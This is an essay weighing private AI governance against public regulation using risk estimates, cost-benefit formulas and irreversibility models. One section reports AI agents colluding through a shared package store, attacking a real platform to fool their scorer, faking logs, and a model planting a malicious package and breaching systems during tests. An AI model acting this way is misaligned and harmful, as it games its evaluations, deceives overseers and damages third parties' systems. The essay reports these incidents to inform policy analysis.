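# Choosing between private governance and public regulation when the harms of AI are uncertain

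## The arrangements to choose between

AI governance means setting rules for artificial intelligence, checking whether developers follow them, and acting when they do not. Companies, standards bodies, private inspectors, courts and public agencies all do some of this work. A government that wants to act on AI has to decide which of them sets the standard developers are held to and which determines when a developer has broken it. It has to make this decision while companies keep releasing new models, and without knowing whether the harms will be trivial or catastrophic.

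Private governance covers the rules that bodies other than the state write, check or enforce. Public regulation covers the requirements that a law or a public agency sets and that the state backs with penalties. Self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce the rules that bind them, is only one form of private governance, though people often treat the two as the same. Hyperdimensional's essay *On Private Governance*, which argues that America should for now rely on private governance at least as much as on law, distinguishes them by noting that a private body can bring in people from outside the industry and that several such bodies can compete.

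### From company policy to prior approval

Hemphill and Longstreet's *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk* places forms of regulation on a spectrum from private autonomy to public involvement. The table applies the same idea to AI, with the least public arrangement at the top.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | The company's own staff | The company, or nobody |
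| Joint industry commitment | A group of companies, sometimes with a government as host | Each company, or an auditor it hires | Customers, investors and the press, by withdrawing their trust |
| Private standard | A standards body or trade association | The company, or a private certifier | Whoever made the standard a condition, such as a buyer or an insurer |
| Licensed verifier | Government sets the outcome; the verifier designs the tests | The verifier | The verifier, by refusing its approval; government can also revoke the verifier's licence |
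| Liability | Legislators and judges, as a general duty of care | Nobody beforehand; a court after the harm | A court, by ordering payment to the injured |
| Binding public rule | A legislature or agency | A public agency | The agency or a court, with fines or orders |
| Prior approval | A legislature or agency | A public agency, before release | The agency, by refusing release |

A company policy is the quickest of these to use. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Its weakness is that the people who halt a release can also resume it. A joint commitment puts some pressure on each company not to be the one that breaks it. The current example is the White House accord of September 2026, which six AI companies signed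 and President Trump called "morally binding".

A private standard binds nobody until a contract, a market or a law requires compliance. An early, loose example in AI is the list of policy principles that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, drew up in 2017. The list includes principles on safety, data quality and cybersecurity.

Licensed verifiers are private inspectors that government approves and oversees. Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* describes a scheme in which government names the outcomes it wants, such as on child safety or biological risk, and inspectors compete for licences by showing how they would test for those outcomes. Government can revoke a licence if an inspector loses its independence or its methods go out of date. California's SB 813, which sets criteria for designating such inspectors, became law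 in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. It needs no special AI statute, because ordinary tort law already imposes a duty of reasonable care, and Hadfield and Freedman note that plaintiffs are already bringing claims against AI developers over self-harm that chatbots facilitated. (One could argue about the order at this point. A lawsuit needs only a judge, while licensed verifiers need a licensing office, so the two could swap places.)

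The next arrangement is binding public rules, such as the EU AI Act. It obliges developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues explain in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). Prior approval is stricter, because developers can't release a model until an agency agrees. A Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models comes close to this (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), but a power to block is weaker than a requirement to seek approval first.

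### Who leads in a mixed arrangement

Few real arrangements fit in a single row of that table. In the United States, a private non-profit body, FINRA, regulates thousands of brokerage firms, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. A private association writes fire codes, and state fire marshals adopt them into law. Hadfield and Freedman give both examples to show that private expertise and public authority usually work together.

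American AI policy in 2026 is also a mixture. The Washington Examiner reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* that large developers have agreed to share their models with a Commerce Department centre, which assesses security risks but does not block releases. In August the White House reviewed a further framework for vetting frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before release. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that participation is voluntary and that only a select group of companies will know the details.

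For most proposals, it is more useful to ask who sets the standard that counts and who has the final say on a breach than to ask whether the arrangement is private or public. The state leads on fire codes, even though it wrote none of the text, because a code has legal force only once a public official adopts it. Companies lead in the Commerce Department's reviews, even though officials do some of the checking, because the companies still decide what to release. FINRA is harder to classify because it leads in day-to-day matters but answers to a supervisor.

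A statute can also unintentionally leave private developers in the lead. Schuett and colleagues distinguish rules, such as a fixed protocol for testing a model, from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". They recommend that lawmakers begin mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulator's capacity. They favor this approach partly because regulators have limited expertise and developers are better placed to invent safety practices, but they also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. If nobody at the agency can challenge a developer's reading of "safe and secure", the developer effectively sets the standard.

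### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever leads can err by leaving a real danger unchecked (a missed danger) or by restricting a safe technology (a needless restriction).

A missed danger hurts the product's users and people who never touched it, such as the owner of a computer system that an AI agent breaks into. The developer also suffers, through lawsuits and lost trust, but seldom bears the full loss. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, complains that developers make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people".

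A needless restriction costs developers and their investors money, and it also hurts everyone who would have used the product. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, cites a 2023 Chinese measure that lists many things generative AI services must not produce. Zhang considers the standard unattainable and expects providers to respond with chatbots that keep refusing requests, so consumers won't get answers they wanted.

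People harmed by too little regulation are easier to identify than people harmed by too much. Reporters can find someone injured by an unsafe product, but nobody can identify the patient who would have recovered with a treatment that no company developed, and even the patient doesn't know. After an accident, this difference probably pushes officials towards restriction. Before an accident, officials may well face more pressure not to regulate, because the companies that would pay for a rule already have lobbyists, while the future victims don't yet know who they are.

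A sensible decision can still end in either error, because whether the danger was real becomes clear only later. A government can also make both errors at once, for example with a detailed rule that costs money and delays useful products but fails to prevent the danger because developers can comply by ticking boxes.

### Harm by private parties and harm by the state

Each arrangement further down the table gives the state more power to prevent harm, but also more power to cause it. *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) builds a general account of institutions on this trade-off. It calls harm by private parties "disorder", which includes theft, negligent injury and monopoly pricing. It calls harm by the state and its agents "dictatorship", which includes outright seizure of property but also regulators helping established firms to keep competitors out. The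 paper then ranks four ways of controlling business, from the one that gives officials the least power to the one that gives them the most: market discipline, private lawsuits, regulation and state ownership. As officials' power increases, losses from disorder fall and losses from dictatorship rise.

Let *x* be the loss that the state causes and *y* the loss that private parties cause, in the same units. For each level of *x* there is a lowest *y* that any workable institution can reach, and these points form a curve called the "institutional possibility frontier". The curve slopes downwards and normally flattens, because each increase in state power prevents less private harm than the last. Society does best where *x* + *y* is smallest. On a smooth curve, that is the point where the slope equals −1, so one more unit of harm from the state would reduce private harm by one unit.

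Suppose, to use invented figures, that under liability alone private parties cause a loss of 100 and the state a loss of 10. Binding rules change these losses to 60 and 25, and prior approval changes them to 50 and 45. The totals are 110, 85 and 95, so binding rules are best, even though prior approval would prevent more private harm. Binding rules still leave a private loss of 60. Djankov and colleagues insist that even the most efficient institution leaves some of both harms, and that the remaining harm doesn't prove someone chose badly.

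The curve differs from one activity to another. Diamond traders deal with each other repeatedly, have roughly similar resources and see little technological change in their trade. They keep order with very little help from the state. People who buy newly issued securities rarely deal with the issuer and have far less power than it does, so much more can go wrong. Djankov and colleagues conclude that regulation is needed only where private arrangements and courts are not enough, and that the case for it is strongest where the parties are very unequal.

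A member of the public harmed by a frontier model is much more like the buyer of securities than the diamond trader. A bank that buys AI services every year and has its own lawyers and engineers is somewhere in between. These differences are a reason to doubt that one arrangement should lead for every harm of AI.

The history in the same paper also suggests that new technology can undermine an arrangement that had worked well enough, by changing the balance of power between the parties. Before 1900 Americans mostly took industrial accidents and commercial disputes to court. Then railways and very large firms emerged, which could hire better lawyers than the people they injured and sometimes bribed the judges. Between 1887 and 1917 regulatory agencies took over much of the courts' work.

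The framework has limits when applied to AI. Most critics of AI regulation fear an agency that is slow, ill-informed or captured (serving the companies it oversees), and "dictatorship" is an awkward name for that. The definition covers capture but not honest mistakes, so anyone using the framework for AI has to add mistakes to the harms the state can cause. The trade-off can also fail, and Djankov and colleagues acknowledge that price controls, for example, can increase both kinds of harm. The most serious difficulty is that one can find the shape of the curve only by observation, and there is very little to observe for the worst dangers of AI.

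### Comparing real arrangements with real ones

Every point on that curve represents an institution, faults included. People arguing about AI policy often overlook the faults on one side. The economist Harold Demsetz described this mistake in 1969, in a passage that Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes at length. Someone who takes the "nirvana approach" compares an existing arrangement with an ideal, finds a gap and concludes that it is inefficient. Demsetz wanted people to compare the arrangements they could actually have.

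Zhang finds the mistake throughout AI governance. Some writers point to the profit motive of AI companies and then recommend government licensing or audits, without asking whether officials have the expertise or speed to do better. Others propose a rule without considering its cost. Still others compare AI with a world in which nobody errs, for instance by demanding fuller explanations from a machine than from a human decision-maker.

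These criticisms are fair, but it is just as easy to make the same mistake in favor of private governance, and Zhang comes close to making it. The essay predicts that companies under sufficient market forces will make their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously", which describes an ideal market. Hyperdimensional compares what private governance *can* be, flexible and open to experiment, with what government usually *is*, although it admits that trusting the AI field to help govern itself is a risk. *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (Cole, 2013) argues that even Demsetz's own work on property rights, published two years before his famous essay, is a perfect example of the nirvana approach.

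One objection to Demsetz's advice is that a strict demand for records would favour whatever is already in place, because only existing arrangements have them. Licensed AI verifiers, for example, have almost no record. It is reasonable to look at similar arrangements in other industries and assume that the new one will share their faults. Self-regulation in AI, the existing arrangement, deserves the same suspicion, because its record comes from models weaker than those now on the way.

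Which arrangement should lead then turns on four questions about the particular harm:

1. How large is the harm, and how likely? Strict control has a cost, and a small or remote harm may not justify it.
2. Can anyone undo it? Lawsuits and fines come after the event, and a government can correct a lenient rule only if the damage leaves it the chance.
3. Who has the information? Whoever leads must be able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, or find out from someone who can.
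4. What incentives do the parties have? A developer that bears little of the harm has less reason to prevent it, and inspectors and officials have interests of their own.

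## Stating how dangerous AI may be

Deciding whether companies or government should lead requires comparing the size and likelihood of a harm with what stricter control would cost and how much of the harm it would prevent. A minister who hears only that AI is "very risky" can't tell whether an agency should take over from company policy. An estimate that the likelihood of harm is "above 1% a year" may be enough, if the answer changes at 1%.

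### The break-even probability

To compare private lead with public lead for one harm, let *p* be the yearly chance that the harm happens if companies stay in the lead, and *H* its size in dollars. Let *s* be the extra share of the harm that public lead would prevent, and *C* the extra yearly cost of public lead. That cost includes the agency's budget, companies' spending on compliance, losses from needless restriction, and losses from harm by officials.

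Under private lead the expected loss is *pH* a year. Under public lead it is *p*(1 − *s*)*H* + *C*. Public lead is better when *psH* is larger than *C*, so the two arrangements are equally good at

p\* = C / (H × s)

This is the break-even probability. Above it, stricter control is worth its extra cost.

To illustrate with invented figures, if public lead costs an extra $2bn a year and would prevent an extra 20% of a $1,000bn harm, then p\* = 2 / (1,000 × 0.2) = 1% a year. Two advisers who put the risk at 1.5% and 4% a year would both favour public lead, despite their disagreement, because both estimates are above p\*.

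Suppose one adviser says 0.1% and the other says 4%, and the government gives them equal weight. The average is 2.05%, so public lead prevents an expected $4.1bn of harm a year and costs $2bn, for a net gain of $2.1bn. Public lead is still worth its cost if the government doubts the second adviser, as long as it gives the 4% figure a weight above about 23%.

Learning the true risk before choosing would still be valuable, because public lead is a mistake if the first adviser is right. If the true risk is 0.1%, public lead prevents only $0.2bn of expected harm a year, for a net loss of $1.8bn. If the risk is 4%, the net gain is $6bn. A government that knew which adviser was right would choose public lead only at 4%, and would gain $3bn a year on average instead of $2.1bn. The difference, $0.9bn a year, is the value of information.

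That $0.9bn is the most the government should pay for research into the question. Real research is worth much less because it can be wrong. An inquiry that picks the right adviser four times in five is worth about $0.12bn a year. One that is right only three times in four is worth nothing, because the government would do best to choose public lead whatever the inquiry found.

### When nobody can defend the weights

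Giving every possibility equal weight is easy but hard to justify. Minimax regret is a rule for people who can list the possibilities but can't say how likely each one is. Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice in the same circumstances. The government finds the largest possible regret for each arrangement, then picks the arrangement with the smallest.

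| Choice | Regret if the risk is 0.1% | Regret if the risk is 4% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lead | 0 | $6.0bn | $6.0bn |
| Public lead | $1.8bn | 0 | $1.8bn |

So the rule favours public lead in this example, though it relies on weights more than it appears to. With two arrangements and a fixed *H* and *s*, a government that minimises its largest regret is in effect comparing the break-even probability with the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates on its list. If the second adviser had said 1.5%, the midpoint would be 0.8% and private lead would win. If a third adviser then said 20%, public lead would win, however poor that adviser's reasons. The main dispute is then over which estimates belong on the list.

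Minimax regret requires a list of possible outcomes, and for some dangers nobody has one. An example is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one again. AI companies are starting to pursue it, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about its likely outcomes.

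### Fat tails and doubtful rules

Everything so far treats the $1,000bn as a known loss. Suppose instead that ninety-nine incidents in a hundred cost $10bn and the hundredth costs $100,000bn. The average is still about $1,000bn, so the break-even probability is still about 1%. But an official who had studied fifty past incidents would have a 60% chance of never having seen a $100,000bn loss. An official who hadn't seen one would put the average at $10bn, calculate a break-even probability of 100% a year, and reject public lead.

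Statisticians call losses fat-tailed when rare, enormous events account for much of the average loss. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss greater than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α. When α is above 1, the average loss is α/(α − 1) times the smallest one. That is 3 times for α = 1.5 and 11 times for α = 1.1, and at α = 1 or below the average is infinite. The record of AI accidents is too short to tell 1.5 from 1.1, yet moving from 1.5 to 1.1 cuts the break-even probability by nearly three-quarters. Real losses have a ceiling, because people can't lose more than everything they have, but the average then depends heavily on where the analyst puts that ceiling.

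The extra share of harm that public regulation would prevent, *s*, is at least as uncertain as the probability of harm, but people argue about it far less. If regulation prevents an extra 2% of the harm instead of 20%, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%. If a clumsy rule displaces better private precautions, *s* is negative and no probability of harm justifies the rule.

An average value of *s* can mislead too. Suppose public rules would prevent 0.35 of the harm if the true risk is 0.1%, but only 0.05 if it is 4%, perhaps because inspectors can't understand the systems that make the risk high. The average share is still 0.2, but the expected saving falls from $4.1bn to about $1.2bn, and public lead now loses $0.8bn a year. An advocate of public rules therefore has to show that they would work in the harder, more dangerous case.

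### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The best-known figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which has been run four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals took part. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts, but this wording leaves out disempowerment.

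The median estimate of 5% is hard to use for two reasons. It describes a typical researcher, but someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right needs the mean, which is three times as high because a minority gave very large numbers. The question also has no end date, so the annual risk depends on the period assumed. A 5% risk is about 0.05% a year over a century, or about 0.25% a year over twenty years.

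Estimates of the risk depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. Before a Harvard event on AI risk began, its audience, who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a close variant of the same question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 question. Their answers shouldn't count as a second opinion, because the models learned from what people have written about the question.

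*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, with 4,260 responses from AI researchers collected in mid-2024. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs, and 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. These results are compatible with the findings above, because a person can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% measures priorities, so it should not be used as a probability in the formula. The response rate was 7.6%, and the answers predate the models now in use.

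Opinion may have moved since. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But that is a view about policy, and people with quite different estimates of the danger can hold it.

The most usable numbers come from LEAP, a standing panel that began with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 1,400 members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026, with specific dates and thresholds. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100bn in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The panel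 also estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, meaning that AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put this chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1% and 10%.

These forecasts lead to different decisions at the illustrative cost of $2bn a year and an extra share prevented of 0.2. The table values the larger catastrophe at $100 trillion, a little less than one year of world output, which is surely too low for about 800 million deaths.

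| Harm | Median expert | Roughly per year | Assumed loss | Break-even per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100bn | 62% by 2050 | 4% | $100bn | 10% |
| Over 10% of people killed, slow progress | 0.08% by 2030 | 0.02% | $100,000bn | 0.01% |
| Over 10% of people killed, rapid progress | 1% by 2030 | 0.2–0.3% | $100,000bn | 0.01% |

Public lead fails for the likely harm but passes for the unlikely one. The slow-progress result is fragile, since halving the share of harm prevented would make costs and benefits about equal. A measure that cost $20bn a year would fail under slow progress but still pass under rapid progress. The first row also has a problem. Fifty deaths at, say, $10m each come to $0.5bn, but they are counted in the question as equal to a loss two hundred times larger.

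Cybercrime happens every year, so estimating its harm doesn't require a probability of disaster. The median expert expects losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46bn with slow AI progress and $70bn with rapid progress. Public regulation that cost $2bn would pay for itself if it cut the $24bn difference by more than about 8%.

A single figure for "the risk of AI" can't adequately describe how dangerous AI may be, and asking for one is probably the most common mistake in the debate. Stout (2026), who is wary of regulation, makes a similar complaint in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, arguing that once people treat AI as one object, they can use any risk to justify sweeping oversight. Stout would instead ask which capability creates the danger and who can access it. A single figure can also favour leniency, when a low average across many mild harms hides a severe one.

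### How far apart the estimates are

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is to work on their disagreement together. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

Individuals' estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" that range from under 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people define the term differently. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects more recent estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI developer Anthropic, gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google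 DeepMind, said about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Williams's condition is the right one because the formula requires the probability of harm *if companies stay in the lead*. Someone who says 5% because they expect governments to step in has given too low a number for this decision. A government reassured by that number would be relying on its own future action.

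Track records can't yet tell anyone whom to believe. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about catastrophic risks, and the superforecasters put an AI catastrophe at 2.13% by 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* still lists it as an open question whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term existential risk. It hopes to find out as the questions about 2030 resolve. Until then, a government that picks weights is mostly expressing a preference for one group's way of thinking. (Developers, who know the systems best, also tend to be more optimistic than other experts about what AI will bring.)

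### The case for treating AI as normal

O'Donovan and colleagues think it is misguided to ask researchers for probabilities, because doing so treats them as having special access to the future and hides how unsure and varied their views are. They consider AI closer to a "normal" technology, a term they take from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They accept that it may transform the economy, but they expect this to take decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous. This would leave time to notice and fix problems. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict the technology because of speculative estimates.

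The forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario replied that people are already adopting AI faster than the essay allows, and that AI systems which do AI research could shorten those decades. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give some support to both points in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to produce. They report that leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users and have spread faster than the personal computer did. They also think progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue or accelerate dramatically. The user numbers don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who are writing more about hospitals and power grids than about people using chatbots on their phones. A better objection is that slow adoption doesn't protect against a harm that begins on the developer's own computers, before anyone has adopted the system.

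A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to choose. If it leaves companies in the lead, it is acting as if the risk were below the break-even probability. Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Their report makes no policy recommendation. Its contributors would have had great difficulty agreeing on one, since Kapoor was in the writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, alongside people who think AI might end humanity.

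### What the break-ins of 2026 change

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that require an AI agent to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of data. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another then found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small-scale fakes.

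Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one contractor did this work at OpenAI over six days. They had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and they say these agents are often unreliable, so the counts are approximate.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where programmers download most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

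In July Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that their surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that explanation after re-running Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model wrote more often that it might do harm, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

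These events should sharply raise some estimates of AI risk. Before 2026, one could reasonably doubt that an AI agent would break into a stranger's computer without being asked. The open questions now are how often this will happen and how much harm it will do. Estimates of the chance that agents will cooperate to get around their limits should also rise. Anthropic found no coordination in its four cases, but METR found it among hundreds of agents at another company that same summer.

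Confidence in testing before release should fall, since Anthropic's own audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. This weakens the case for letting private governance lead, but it doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for letting public regulation lead, because a public agency using the same tests would have missed the same misbehaviour. However, Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. A public rule that required and checked such isolation might therefore prevent a large share of this harm at little cost.

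The break-ins should not change other estimates. They are no evidence about job losses or misinformation, and hardly any about whether a novice could build a biological weapon with AI's help. They don't show how often models would break into systems in ordinary use, because the tests involved hacking tasks and ran without the usual safeguards. They don't provide a rate either. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents, but only 9.2 million showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look. Neither company's incidents came near 50 deaths or $100bn.

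The estimates of extinction risk are harder to settle. The agents at OpenAI tampered with records and worked together against their overseers' wishes, as people worried about losing control of AI had predicted. But they did so to pass a test, and Anthropic found no sign in its own cases of goals beyond the assigned task. If, for illustration, such events are three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, Bayes' rule would raise the concerned forecasters' estimate from 20% to 43% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 0.36%. The two estimates would still be more than a hundredfold apart. The LEAP panel answered before July, so its figures don't take these events into account.

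### What a quiet record is worth

The lack of a disaster so far is good evidence that AI is safe only if somebody was likely to notice a problem, yet people often treat it as proof. Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which had happened in January and came to light only in August. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release tests can also miss a dangerous ability, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

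A catastrophe on the scale of $1,000bn would be noticed, but a few years without one are only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the two advisers, who put the risk at 0.1% and 4% a year, are again given equal weight. The first would expect five years without a catastrophe, but the second would also have given that an 82% chance. After those five years, the weight on 4% should fall only from 50% to 45%. It would take about thirty years without a catastrophe to bring it down to 23%, the point at which private lead becomes the better choice, and that assumes models do not become more dangerous over the period.

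## Asking whether the harm can be undone

Two governments can agree on how dangerous an AI model is and still be right to make different decisions about it. A government that can get the model withdrawn as soon as trouble appears risks a short period of harm. If thousands of people already have their own copies, the harm may go on for years, and no government can do much about it. A decision therefore needs to take into account both how dangerous the model is and what anyone could still do after a mistake.

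### The value of waiting

Economists first worked this out for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a natural area if development is permanent and nobody yet knows its consequences. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with two periods. A government can preserve or develop a tract of land in each period, but land developed in the first stays developed in the second. At the start of the second period, the government learns what development is worth.

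Suppose, using invented figures, that developing land now brings $10m in the first period. In the second period, developed land brings either a gain of $100m or a loss of $80m, with equal chances, and preserved land brings nothing. An analyst using the average would put the second-period benefit of development at $10m. Developing now then seems to be worth $20m and developing later only $10m, so the analyst recommends developing now.

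But a government that waits won't develop the land after bad news. It gains $100m half the time and nothing otherwise, so waiting is worth $50m on average. The analyst undervalued waiting by $40m, which is the option value. If *B* is the second-period benefit of development, the option value is E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0), where E means the average. It is never negative, because a government that decides after the news can always do at least as well as one that decides before.

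The benefits of developing at once can outweigh the option value of waiting. If development brought $60m in the first period instead of $10m, developing at once would be worth $70m, while waiting would still be worth only $50m. Arrow and Fisher accepted this, and treated irreversibility as something to weigh against the other costs and benefits. Fisher also points out that waiting is valuable only if the government learns something in the meantime and remains free to act on it. A pause in AI development during which nobody investigated anything would have no option value.

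### If only use reveals the harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that nobody can discover whether a technology is harmful until people use it.

There are again two periods, and in each one society chooses how widely to use the technology, from not at all (0) to fully (1). Full use brings a benefit *b* per period and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The prior probability that the technology is harmful is *μ*. A harmful technology does damage for as long as people use it, so *μ* is different from the yearly chances of disaster in the previous section. The weight that society gives to the second period compared with the first is *δ*. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the level of use, so full use reveals the harm for certain and half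 use reveals it half the time.

Take a full release that the government can reverse. The expected benefit in the first period is *b* − *μd*. After that the government knows the truth. It withdraws a harmful technology and gets nothing further, but with probability 1 − *μ* the technology is safe and brings *b* again. The total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is at least zero, so that release is worth it, when

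μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

If the release is irreversible, whatever share *x* society releases in the first period stays in use in the second. Society can still start small and expand if no harm appears. The expected value of doing so is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The part before the plus sign in the middle is what society would get by releasing *x* now and everything later, whatever it learned. The rest is the gain from learning. It contains *x*, the chance of discovering the harm, multiplied by 1 − *x*, the share of use that society can still hold back. A full release teaches the most but leaves nothing to hold back, so the gain from learning is then zero. Full release is still best if the last bit of extra use is worth having, which requires *b* − *μd* ≥ *δμ*(*d* − *b*), or

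μ ≤ b / ((1 + δ)d − δb)

With *b* = 1, *d* = 10 and *δ* = 0.95, full release is the right choice up to a 17.8% chance of harm if it is reversible, but only up to 5.4% if it isn't. If nobody could learn anything, the limit would be *b*/*d*, or 10%, in both cases. The next table gives the best first step at several probabilities of harm.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Reversible release | Irreversible release |
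|---|---|---|
| 4% | Full | Full |
| 8% | Full | About 65% |
| 10% | Full | Half |
| 15% | Full | None |
| 20% | None | None |

(The January 2024 draft of the paper prints *d* − *δb* in the formula for reversible release, which would give 21.5%. That is a slip, because the draft's own objective leads to *d* + *δb*. Its formula for partial release has a similar error, and the figures here follow from the objective.)

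In the row for 15%, a reversible release loses 0.5 on average in the first period and gains 0.81 in the second, so it is worth 0.31. An irreversible full release loses money in both periods, for a total of −0.98. A minister who accepts the 15% estimate should therefore release the technology to everybody if the release can be reversed, and refuse it if it can't.

In this model, though, a release is reversible only in the sense that the government can prevent further damage. It can't repair the damage of the first period, which matters most when the damage is huge. If *d* is 1,000 instead of 10, the limits fall to 0.19% for a reversible release and 0.05% for an irreversible one, so the power to withdraw a release helps little.

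The lengths of the two periods matter even more. Gans gives the second period slightly less weight than the first, as if people took a year to notice the harm and were then stuck with it for only one more year. If the second period counted ten times as much as the first because it lasted much longer, the limits would be 55% and 1%. So a government needs to know how quickly people would notice the harm and how long society would then have to live with it.

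### If time reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. A disaster comes to light at a random time that doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched. Each year that passes without one therefore makes a disaster less likely, and the only drawback of waiting is the lost benefits of the technology.

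When a disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and they suffer the damage for ever. The damage is also larger the more capable the technology has become. A sector should switch only when its extra output this year is larger than

(chance of a disaster this year) × (chance of being stuck) × (lifetime loss if stuck)

At first, only sectors with little potential damage pass this test. As years go by without a disaster, a disaster seems less likely and more sectors pass, so the best path of adoption is gradual and usually speeds up later.

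In their numerical example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening and, if it does, arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

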